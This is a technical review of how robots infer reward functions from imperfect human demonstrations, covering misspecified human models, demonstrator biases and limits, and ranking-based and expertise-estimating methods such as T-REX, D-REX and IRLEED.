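The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error. An operator might move the arm in the best direction only 40% of the time and choose among the other directions in some odd pattern, and the robot would still learn which policies are best. The theorem requires the operator to choose the best action more often than any other and to take every action occasionally. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can violate the first condition. If the operator usually turns too early at one corner of the table, the most frequent action there is wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies.

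None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about what their actions do. Researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, so errors in it are common. But the analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so even a tiny difference counts as a failure.

Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore repeated the analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using their 0-to-1 measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. If the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. If the person's behaviour changes in small, arbitrary ways, no guarantee below 1 is possible for any continuous human model, meaning one in which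 a slight change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly. This includes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

An operator can behave almost identically under opposite rankings of the two routes, which is why such a small change can matter so much. Route B is 2 units longer than route A, so a laptop penalty of 2.01 makes route B better by 0.01 points, and a penalty of 1.99 makes it worse by 0.01. With a β of 1, the operator would take route B on 50.25% of trips in the first case and 49.75% in the second.

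In that case a mistake would lose the operator only 0.01 points per trip. But a nearly even split can also come from someone who cares a great deal and is very bad at handling the arm. With a penalty of 5 and a β of 0.0033, the operator again takes route B on 50.25% of trips. If a slight tendency to drift towards the laptop moved one trip in 200 from route B to route A, route A would become the more common choice and the robot would infer that it is better. The operator would then lose 3 points per trip. Small errors in the human model are therefore most dangerous with unskilled demonstrators, because their behaviour depends least on what they want.

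These theorems cover all possible reward functions, but Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidates, as the coffee robot's four features do, could avoid some of the failures.

### When better models do give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* by proving that, when actions can vary continuously, a robot can infer a reward very different from a person's true one even if the person behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts. This holds for any human model and any set of demonstrations.

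In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, as if setting a dial. A person whose reward parameter θ is near 0 prefers low settings, and one whose θ is near 1 prefers high ones. The robot sees a single choice, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. The person behaves as the model predicts except in a tiny interval around 1, which they favour by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the overall difference from the model is negligible. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the actions the robot observes.

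They then prove a more encouraging result. Let θ\* be the true weights and θ̃ the weights that the robot infers. On average over the sets of demonstrations that the person might give,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person's behaviour and the robot's model)

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the states that the person visits. It is zero if the model is exact. The limit on the squared error in the weights is proportional to the divergence, so a model with a quarter of the divergence halves the limit on the error itself.

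The bound assumes that a single set of weights fits the demonstrations best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, with the constant c measuring its strength. Roughly, this means that if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even on a grid of nine squares, where the value of moving up is the larger of the weight θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is therefore the best action when θ is low or high, but not in between.

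The theorems are compatible because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate show that a model cannot guarantee a good reward for every person close to it, and the pessimistic theorem from Hong and colleagues also shows this. The encouraging theorem concerns the average error, and its assumptions exclude some of the worst cases. For instance, small errors in the discount factor cause harm through potential shaping, which cannot happen if only one reward fits best.

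The papers also measure the error differently. Laptop penalties of 2.01 and 1.99 differ by only 0.02, so Hong and colleagues would count the error as tiny. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because the two penalties rank the routes in opposite orders. A distance between rankings exaggerates mistakes about things the operator barely cares about, but a distance between weights can be small even when the error changes what the robot does. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small errors in the weights, so they do not try to bound the robot's performance.

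Skalse and Abate object that most real demonstrations fit many rewards equally well, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9, while the divergence between always taking one action and choosing among five at random is 1.6. The theorem gives a good reason to expect that better human models will lead to better rewards, but a designer cannot use it to show that a particular model is good enough.

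### Experiments with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the learned reward grows smoothly as the robot's model of the human gets worse. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a valuable goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1 point, and the robot had to infer what the goal was worth. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. In both cases, small departures from the robot's model caused small errors in the learned reward, with no sudden jumps.

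Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how a person flew. Ten people played a version of the game and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce a series of human models. The closer the robot's human model was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

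This evidence from real mistakes is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The robot had to infer only one number, and the demonstrations came from a single policy that blended the behaviour of ten people. The models also improved by moving straight towards the correct answer, which is not guaranteed when a designer corrects one bias but leaves another in place.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared robots that know a person's bias with robots that don't. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing the standard calculation of how good each state is, one part at a time. For example, shortening the time horizon produces a myopic person, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist. They then gave each simulated person's behaviour to a robot that knew exactly how that person reasoned.

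In small random environments, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting at which the robot learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Biases help when they make behaviour depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, for example, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they valued speed a little, but left the road to overtake if they valued it a lot.

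| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the robot gives to the driver's true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the published scores. There were four possible rewards, so 25% is no better than guessing. The practical benefit was smaller than one might expect from these figures. With another inference method that produces a single reward, the robot's normalised performance was 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86 respectively, so it drove fairly well even after learning from the uninformative drivers.

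But when the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its starting beliefs. In one case, a myopic person walked to a nearby reward because they could not see as far as a larger one. The robot inferred that the distant reward was not much better. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias was enough, even if the robot was wrong about its strength. A robot that assumed the wrong form of myopia also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

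Ghosal and colleagues were less critical of the Boltzmann model, finding that it helps even when people are systematically biased. The difference may be due to β, which Chan and colleagues fixed at 10 in this comparison, while Ghosal and colleagues fitted it to each person. A robot that treats a biased person as very unreliable learns little from them, but it is less likely to become confident in a wrong reward. Fitting β is therefore a sensible precaution if the designer doesn't know what biases to expect, but it cannot recover the extra information that a correctly identified bias provides.

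### Recent tests with people

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people, and recent studies have only begun to collect it from real ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of 2012–2024 research on preference learning, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. In its own study, eight participants rated trajectories, and the researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings. Participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned similar scores under the task's built-in reward, which the simulated raters did not do. Even so, the paper's method produced policies that performed about equally well whether it used human or simulated ratings.

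That is mildly reassuring about ratings, but the study did not measure how far participants departed from a particular model of human behaviour. Rating a trajectory is also easier than producing one. A demonstrator may be unable to show the behaviour they want, or may focus on some features and neglect others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, attribute such neglect to mental load and physical difficulty. A single β cannot represent it, because the same person may be careful about keeping the cup upright but careless about the laptop.

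## How non-expert demonstrators mislead a robot

A non-expert's behaviour can depart from their intention in at least four ways, and each pushes the robot towards a different wrong reward.

| Problem | Example with the coffee arm | What the robot may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven attention | The person watches the cup and forgets the laptop | The laptop hardly matters |
| Limited ability | The person cannot steer the arm round the laptop | They prefer the shorter route |
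| Inconsistency | One person varies from trip to trip, or two people have different habits | The operator has weak preferences, or wants something in between |
| Poor command of the robot | The cup tilts whenever the joystick moves the arm sideways | A tilted cup is acceptable |

One demonstration may contain all four problems.

### Uneven attention

Merker and colleagues extend the Boltzmann model by giving each feature its own rationality parameter. A high βᵢ means that the person reliably acts on their wishes about feature i. A βᵢ of zero means that those wishes have no effect on the demonstration. The probability of a trajectory becomes

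P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ)) / Z(θ, β)

where the sum runs over the features, and Z adds up the same exponential for every possible trajectory.

In this formula, each weight θᵢ appears only as part of the product βᵢθᵢ, both in the numerator and in Z. Two people with the same products therefore produce the same demonstrations with the same probabilities, even if they want different things. Here are four people's values for the distance from the laptop:

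| Person | Attention (β) | Weight (θ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays attention but doesn't care | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares but forgets about it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pays full attention and cares a little | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays partial attention and cares more | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The robot cannot tell the first two people apart, or the last two, however many demonstrations it sees.

When β differs between features, it changes the ratios between the weights and can therefore change the ranking of routes, whereas a single β only rescales the whole reward. Suppose the coffee operator, whose weight for distance from the person is 3, attends fully to everything except the person, for whom β is one third. A robot that assumes equal attention learns a weight of 1, which is low enough that it carries the cup round on the person's side. If β for the person were above about 0.43, the robot would still choose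 the far side.

Neglected features and features that the person doesn't care about both tend to vary a lot between demonstrations, so standard methods give both a low weight. This is sometimes harmless for a neglected feature. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, a demonstrator who ignored the arm's height still taught a fairly good reward, apparently because routes that did well on the other three features also tended to keep the arm low.

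### Limited ability

Suppose a novice can manage only route A, the short one past the laptop. They would take it whether or not they cared about the laptop, so the probability of seeing route A is 1 in both cases, and the robot's estimated probability that they care should stay at 0.5. If the robot wrongly assumes they could also have taken route B, it treats route A as a choice, and so as evidence that they don't care about the laptop.

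| Trips by route A | Belief if the robot knows that B was impossible | Belief if it assumes B was possible (β = 1) | Belief if it assumes B was possible (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Less than 0.001 | 0.07 |

Lowering β only delays the wrong conclusion here. The person never takes route B, so the evidence always points the same way.

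Freedman and colleagues studied mismatches between the options a person has and the options the robot assumes they have. They simulated demonstrators in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal, with 24 cases for each kind of mismatch. They measured regret, the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that assumes the correct options. Regret is negative when a mismatch happens to help.

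| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

The figures in the top two rows cancel out, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must when the person gives the same demonstration with either of two choice sets. Swapping the person's set with the robot's then turns a loss into an equal gain, so a robot that is equally likely to err in either direction breaks even on average. This result gives little reassurance about learning from novices, because most methods err in one direction only, by assuming that a person could have produced any trajectory, and because a novice's limits usually change what they demonstrate.

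The last row shows the most dangerous mismatch. Imagine that a novice can either take route A or knock into the laptop, and takes route A because they care about the laptop. The robot's assumed set of options leaves out the collision, so it compares route A only with wider detours. Of these, route A is the worst choice for someone who cares about the laptop, so the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. A robot whose assumed set includes too much avoids this extreme, because that set also contains the collision that the person avoided. The average regret of 2.059 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst at 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch.

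People can also lack an option because it doesn't occur to them. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often use "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and it also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best path was long and crossed some lava, and from this the robot inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666. The robot was also less certain than it should have been, so checking only its own confidence would not have revealed this particular kind of error.

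### Assuming that people can do less

It may be better for a robot to underestimate what a person can do than to overestimate it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, compare the worst case of each error when the demonstrator is perfectly rational. A robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward, as in the table of trips by route A. If it underestimates them, the worst it can do is learn nothing, because when it thinks the demonstration was the only thing the person could do, every reward explains it equally well.

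Jonnavittula and Losey's analysis also implies that a robot becomes overconfident if it assumes the demonstrator had too many options, and too cautious if it assumes too few. Freedman and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their simulations. The difference may come from how the human is modelled, since Jonnavittula and Losey's proof holds only for a flawless demonstrator and the simulated robots used the Boltzmann formula. Under that formula, if one unchosen route counts against one reward and another counts equally against a rival reward, deleting one of the routes tips the robot's belief towards one reward. Underestimating the demonstrator's options protects against the worst case that Jonnavittula and Losey describe, but it does not guarantee that the robot will be cautious.

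Waiting for the person to reveal their limits would take the robot too long, because people try to show good behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone who can either tilt a cup or flip it over completely. With a β of 5, the chance that this person flips the cup even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their robot instead compares each demonstration with alternatives that the person could probably have produced. It generates three kinds: one with small random errors, one that needs fewer joystick commands, and one in which the commands change less often. It then works out which rewards would make the real demonstration better than these. Suppose the robot compares route A only with a shakier version that is just as long but brushes against the laptop. If the operator cares about the laptop, passing it loses 5 points and brushing against it loses, say, 10. The operator would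 then choose route A over the shaky version 99% of the time, compared with 50% if they didn't care. Seeing route A raises the robot's estimate of the probability that they care from 0.5 to 0.67, whereas the usual method lowered it to 0.05.

Ten students tested this by steering a real seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. In one task they had to carry coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A robot that assumed the students could have made any motion learned to tilt the cup as they had. The robot that used all three kinds of variation estimated the intended reward more accurately and had lower regret, and the students rated it higher. It also did better than a robot that considered only random errors.

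The study shows that a robot can learn to do better than a person whose controls prevent them from doing what they want. But the researchers created that obstacle and knew what the students were aiming for. The method treats every demonstration as the best the person could manage, so an expert who tilts a cup slightly on purpose, perhaps to cool the coffee or to start pouring, could get worse results from this robot than from one that treats the tilt as intentional. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the settings for generating variations need tuning, possibly for each environment.

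### Inconsistent demonstrations

Novices also vary from one attempt to the next. Most measurements of the effect come from imitation, in which a policy learns to copy the demonstrated actions without inferring a reward. An early comparison, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), used 50 demonstrations per task from each of six people: two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two inexperienced ones. The tasks included putting a drinks can in a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod. The table gives the success rates of simulated robots that learned from the experienced pair, the inexperienced pair or both.

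| Demonstrations | Can, simple imitation | Can, imitation with memory | Nut, simple imitation | Nut, imitation with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| All 200 | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' data made the simple imitator worse at both tasks but helped the imitator with memory. The imitator with memory uses what has already happened in the run, which may make it better at learning from people who solve a task in different ways. Whether adding inconsistent data helps therefore depends on the learner.

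A robot can learn poorly from successful demonstrations if they are inconsistent. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) generated sets of 30 simulated demonstrations, all of which completed the task. Policies trained on demonstrations with a consistent path, grip angle and timing grasped an object 87.5% of the time. Varying only the path cut this to 10%, and varying only the grip angle or only the timing cut it to 2.5%.

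Twenty novices then taught a real robot arm. Half practised with a headset display that showed where to move, how to grip and when they were going too fast. The other half practised just as much without guidance. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without the display, and a separate policy was trained on each person's demonstrations.

| Task for the robot | Guided group, before and after practice | Unguided group, before and after practice |
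|---|---|---|
| Lift the prism used in practice | 14% → 75% | 17% → 15% |
| Lift a cube | 22% → 91% | 22% → 25% |

Ninety unguided practice demonstrations made almost no difference, perhaps because people saw themselves succeed each time and had no reason to change. The guided group still had an advantage two months later, when the robots they taught picked up unfamiliar fruit 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. An earlier study, *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* by Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), found that training novices made the motor skills they taught an average of 79% more accurate. Teaching robots seems to be a separate skill that people do not learn just by performing the task.

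In some of these cases, inconsistency probably harms a reward learner less than an imitator. If a person grips a block at a different angle each time because the angle doesn't matter, an imitator has to reconcile conflicting actions, while a reward learner can correctly give the angle a weight near zero. But if a novice can't hold a full cup level, the reward learner would wrongly conclude that the cup's angle doesn't matter either. There is some direct evidence that mixed skill also harms learned rewards. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* studied robots that learn a reward from videos of people or robots with different bodies, and found that earlier methods struggled to learn rewards that generalise when the quality of the demonstrations varied.

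Whether demonstrations appear consistent also depends on what the robot measures. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had people steer a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. With the same ordinary display, six novices succeeded in 53.3% of trials and four experts in 90.0%. The novices' hand movements were longer and varied more in smoothness between trials. Another six novices, who saw the robot's hand as a set of points with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 73.5% of trials. Their demonstrations produced the weakest policy of any trained on novice data when the robot observed the whole scene, with 46.3% success within 400 time steps, but the strongest when it observed the points on the hand and the mug, with 57.3%. The groups were small and one of the experts was an author of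 the study, but the reversal suggests a problem for reward learning too, because a robot may detect no clear preference in the demonstrations of a person who steers consistently by a cue it doesn't measure.

Differences between people cause a further error if the robot pools their demonstrations. Suppose one person always takes route A and another always takes route B. A maximum-entropy learner that treats them as one person fits the even split by setting the laptop penalty at 2, which makes the two routes equally good. If the first person doesn't mind the laptop and the second has a penalty of 5, the learned penalty is wrong for both.

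### Interventions at the wrong moment

Some robots learn from the moments when a supervisor takes over the controls. They treat an intervention as a sign that they have just done something wrong, so people need to intervene at about the right time. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this timing by showing two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

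A robot arm can cross much of a table in three seconds, so an operator who dislikes it passing over a laptop may react only once it is moving away. If the robot applies the penalty to what it was doing when the operator reacted, it may learn to avoid the part of the route that the operator liked.

Zhang and colleagues designed a learning method that tolerates erratic interventions instead of correcting their timing. The robot gets 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 point for whatever it did just before an intervention. Because interventions are erratic, the same action may lead to very different totals. An ordinary learner tracks only the average total, but theirs estimates the whole range for each action, ignores the most optimistic estimates and chooses actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. On a simulated task of arranging boxes, it succeeded 94% of the time, 44% better than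 the next-best method. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it passed 90% success within an hour.

These results show that a robot can learn useful behaviour from badly timed interventions, but not that it can work out what the operator wanted, because it already received a reward for finishing the task. In the simulations, people decided only when to intervene, and a trained policy supplied the corrections. Estimating a range of outcomes can also help with other kinds of uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from handling people's inconsistency.

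### Poor command of the robot

A person may know what to do and still be unable to get the robot to do it. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novices who steer robots remotely tend to move more slowly than experts, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations. Each of these could distort the reward the robot learns. For example, if speed is one of the reward's features, the robot could learn a reward for moving slowly when the novice was only hesitating.

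The size of the problem depends on how people control the robot. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to demonstrate three tasks in three ways: guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures that the arm followed. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times, except for a few that were unsafe to repeat and were counted as failures.

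| Method | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable | Time to demonstrate cable wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% | 24 seconds |
| Joystick | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% | 65 seconds |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% | 75 seconds |

Every participant found guiding the arm by hand easiest, but the joystick worked better for the peg, which needed little more than a straight approach from above. With so few participants, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The robot only replayed the recordings, so the failures came from the demonstrations, not from a learning algorithm.

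Most failures were handling errors, not misunderstandings of the task. Grips slipped, the probe missed its target, and people left out the final placement or wrapped the cable too few times. These errors are a serious problem for a robot that infers a reward from the recordings. If a person stops after one loop of cable because the controls are tiring, a robot that assumes the person's behaviour is near-optimal will conclude that the second loop wasn't worth the effort. The joystick can also add misleading patterns, because users have to move the arm and turn it in separate steps. Someone who carries a tilted cup across the table and then straightens it appears not to mind the tilt.

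People can misjudge a robot even when they only rate its behaviour. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), Gong and Zhang showed online participants a robot delivering coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep the robot dry but might make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. Participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale against 2.83 for the wheeled robot.

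A learner that assumed people knew the real chance of spilling inferred the opposite, that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. If someone expects an umbrella to cause spills, they may rate using it poorly even though they want the robot dry. A learner that knows spills are unlikely will conclude from the poor rating that they don't mind the robot getting wet.

Gong and Zhang's own method infers people's beliefs about the robot and their preferences together, and it got the direction of both comparisons right. It relies on an assumption about how people turn beliefs and preferences into ratings, and they accept that other combinations may fit the ratings equally well. The test was also coarse, since it checked only which robot people cared about more.

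### When more demonstrations help

More demonstrations reduce random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a person wants the arm to pass 40 centimetres from a laptop and typically misses by 10 centimetres in a random direction. The average of 25 trips will typically be within about 2 centimetres of what they want. If they instead pass 10 centimetres too close every time, because they misjudge the distance on a screen, the average stays 10 centimetres off after any number of trips, and the robot becomes more confident in the wrong distance.

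More data does not correct most of the errors that distort rewards. If a person forgets the laptop, extra trips give a more precise estimate of the product of attention and weight, but they do not separate the two. If a person can manage only route A, each extra trip makes the robot more confident that they prefer it. Interventions whose delays vary at random still contain some information on average, but if the operator is always a second late, the robot will keep attributing the intervention to the wrong moment. When two people want different things, more data from both makes the robot more confident in a compromise that suits neither.

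Mandlekar and colleagues found that more demonstrations did not by themselves lead to better performance. On the square nut task, a simple imitator succeeded 78.7% of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but 52.7% of the time when trained on 300 from six operators of mixed skill. Giving the imitator memory narrowed the gap to 84.0% against 78.0%, but the larger set still produced the lower success rate.

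The most direct test for rewards is Merker and colleagues' study, in which 12 people taught a real robot arm. The robot started with demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person, and each participant added three more. Although the participants knew all four objectives, their demonstrations slightly lowered the robot's score, by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants first watched the robot carry out what it had learned, the score fell about as much, by 0.016, and many misidentified the feature the robot had got wrong. The changes are small, and because the participants had moderate experience with robots, the study is weak evidence about complete beginners. But it does show that people who know what matters and are trying to teach it can still fail to supply the missing information.

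More data can correct a persistent error if the data come from a source that does not share it. Another demonstrator may have different limits, and different controls may not tilt the cup. A novice who cannot steer the arm around the laptop can still watch it take both routes and say which was better.

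## Methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators

A robot can sometimes learn a better goal than its demonstrators show, but only if it has information besides the demonstrations, such as a ranking of attempts, a record of who gave which demonstration, a limit on how far each person falls short, or an answer to a question. If that information is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too.

### Learning from ranked attempts

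Suppose a novice guides a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop three times, at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, and says each trip was better than the last. A maximum-entropy learner ignores this ranking and matches the average distance of 10 centimetres. If it assumes the novice could have chosen any distance from 0 to 50 centimetres, random choices would average 25, so it infers a reward for keeping the cup near the laptop. A robot that maximised this reward would brush against the laptop. A learner that uses the ranking infers a reward for keeping the cup away from the laptop, because the better trips were further away. It can then plan a route at 50 centimetres, further away than any of the novice's trips.

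Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A neural network gives each state a reward, and R̂(ξ) is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to ranked pairs and minimises

loss = −Σ log { exp(R̂(better)) / [exp(R̂(better)) + exp(R̂(worse))] }

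The loss falls as the network gives better attempts higher totals. T-REX gets thousands of training pairs from a dozen attempts by cutting them into short clips and assuming that each clip has the same rank as its attempt. This is sometimes wrong, since a bad attempt can contain a good clip. The robot then maximises the learned reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. One advantage over standard inverse reinforcement learning is that the rankings rule out a constant reward. Such a reward is consistent with any demonstrator assumed to be flawless, but it gives equal totals to attempts of the same length, so it cannot account for one being ranked above another.

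In 2019, Brown and colleagues took 12 attempts at each of eight Atari video games from a partly trained program and ranked them by their real scores. T-REX, their method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations, beat the best attempt in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best attempt. But it scored nothing in Hero, where the best attempt scored 13,235. In Pong, it did slightly better than the demonstrations, although the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

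Two other tests involved people. In one, T-REX learned from recordings of novices playing five games, ranked by their true scores, and beat the best human attempt in three. In the other, online workers watched pairs of the program's attempts and picked the better one. Their majority choices agreed with the true ranking only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of eight games. Neither test combined novice demonstrations with novice rankings, though a household robot would probably have to learn from both.

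A ranking also can't show the robot where a trend stops unless some of the ranked attempts go too far. The novice who preferred 15 centimetres to 10 may be satisfied with 30 and see no benefit in 50, especially if the extra distance brings the cup closer to a person.

### Rankings without a person

Ranking attempts takes effort, and existing recordings may have no rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, let the robot make its own. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

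1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy many times, replacing a varying share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank runs with fewer random actions above runs with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and maximise it.

The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that extra noise makes behaviour worse. If so, features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and features that stay equally common probably don't matter. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, including by 77% with a hopping robot and by 418% with a running one. As in most of the T-REX tests, the demonstrators were partly trained programs.

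Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a robot is certain to do better than its demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > m + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and m is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and those of the robot's policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every feature lies between 0 and 1, so returns are at most about 100. Even if m were 0, the demonstrator would have to fall more than 2 points short of the best return with an error of 0.01, and more than 20 points short with an error of 0.1. The gap may have to be larger still, because even a robot that plans perfectly can behave differently from the best policy if its learned reward is slightly wrong, which makes m greater than 0. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement but may also make the learned reward less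 accurate, and the theorem does not establish which effect is larger.

D-REX has a serious weakness with novices. It can correct their random slips, but it treats a consistent mistake as something they wanted, because noise disrupts habits as well as preferences. If someone's controls always take the arm close to the laptop, noisy copies of the demonstrations will tend to stray from that path and often end up further away. D-REX will then rank the runs nearest the laptop highest and learn that being near it is good. If the person forgets about the laptop and passes it at varying distances, noise may make little difference to the distance, and D-REX will ignore the laptop.

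Later work still uses comparisons, but in different ways. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, describes a method that estimates how probable different rewards are from a small number of human comparisons. It takes minutes, where earlier Bayesian methods would have taken days, and a robot can use the resulting measure of uncertainty to act cautiously or ask for help. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons on a much larger scale, with over a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. Earlier general-purpose reward models learned from scores for progress through a task, which made clumsy or failed attempts hard to use. Comparisons make these attempts usable, and also improved the reward model even when it trained only on expert demonstrations. But *Robometer* obtains its comparisons without extra human labelling, so they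 do not record what any particular operator prefers.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the robot knows who gave each demonstration, it can try to work out how skilled each person is. This was the aim of *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020). Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe each person i by a rationality parameter βᵢ and a bias bᵢ. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability that person i produces a trajectory ξ is proportional to

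exp(βᵢ(θ + bᵢ)·Φ(ξ))

Everyone shares the same true weights θ. A low βᵢ represents random slips, while bᵢ represents a consistent bias, such as caring too little about the laptop. The method, IRLEED, fits θ, β and b to make everyone's demonstrations as probable as possible. Each person influences the shared weights in proportion to their βᵢ, so more reliable people have more influence. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if a maximum-entropy learner instead treats equal numbers of demonstrations from several people as the work of one expert, its policy earns exactly their average return.

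However, the demonstrations cannot separate θ from the biases. Adding 1 to the laptop weight in θ and subtracting 1 from everyone's laptop bias leaves every probability unchanged. The method could also set θ to zero and attribute all behaviour to bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases, which favours a θ close to the weights that everyone's behaviour suggests.

For example, suppose the operator's weight for distance from the laptop is 2, and three equally reliable people behave as if it were 1, 2 and 3. If the penalty is the square of each bias, the best shared weight is their average, 2, which is correct. But if all three use a joystick that makes the laptop hard to avoid, they might behave as if the weight were 0, 0.5 and 1. The best shared weight would then be 0.5. IRLEED can remove biases that differ between people, but a bias they share stays in its estimate of what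 the operator wants.

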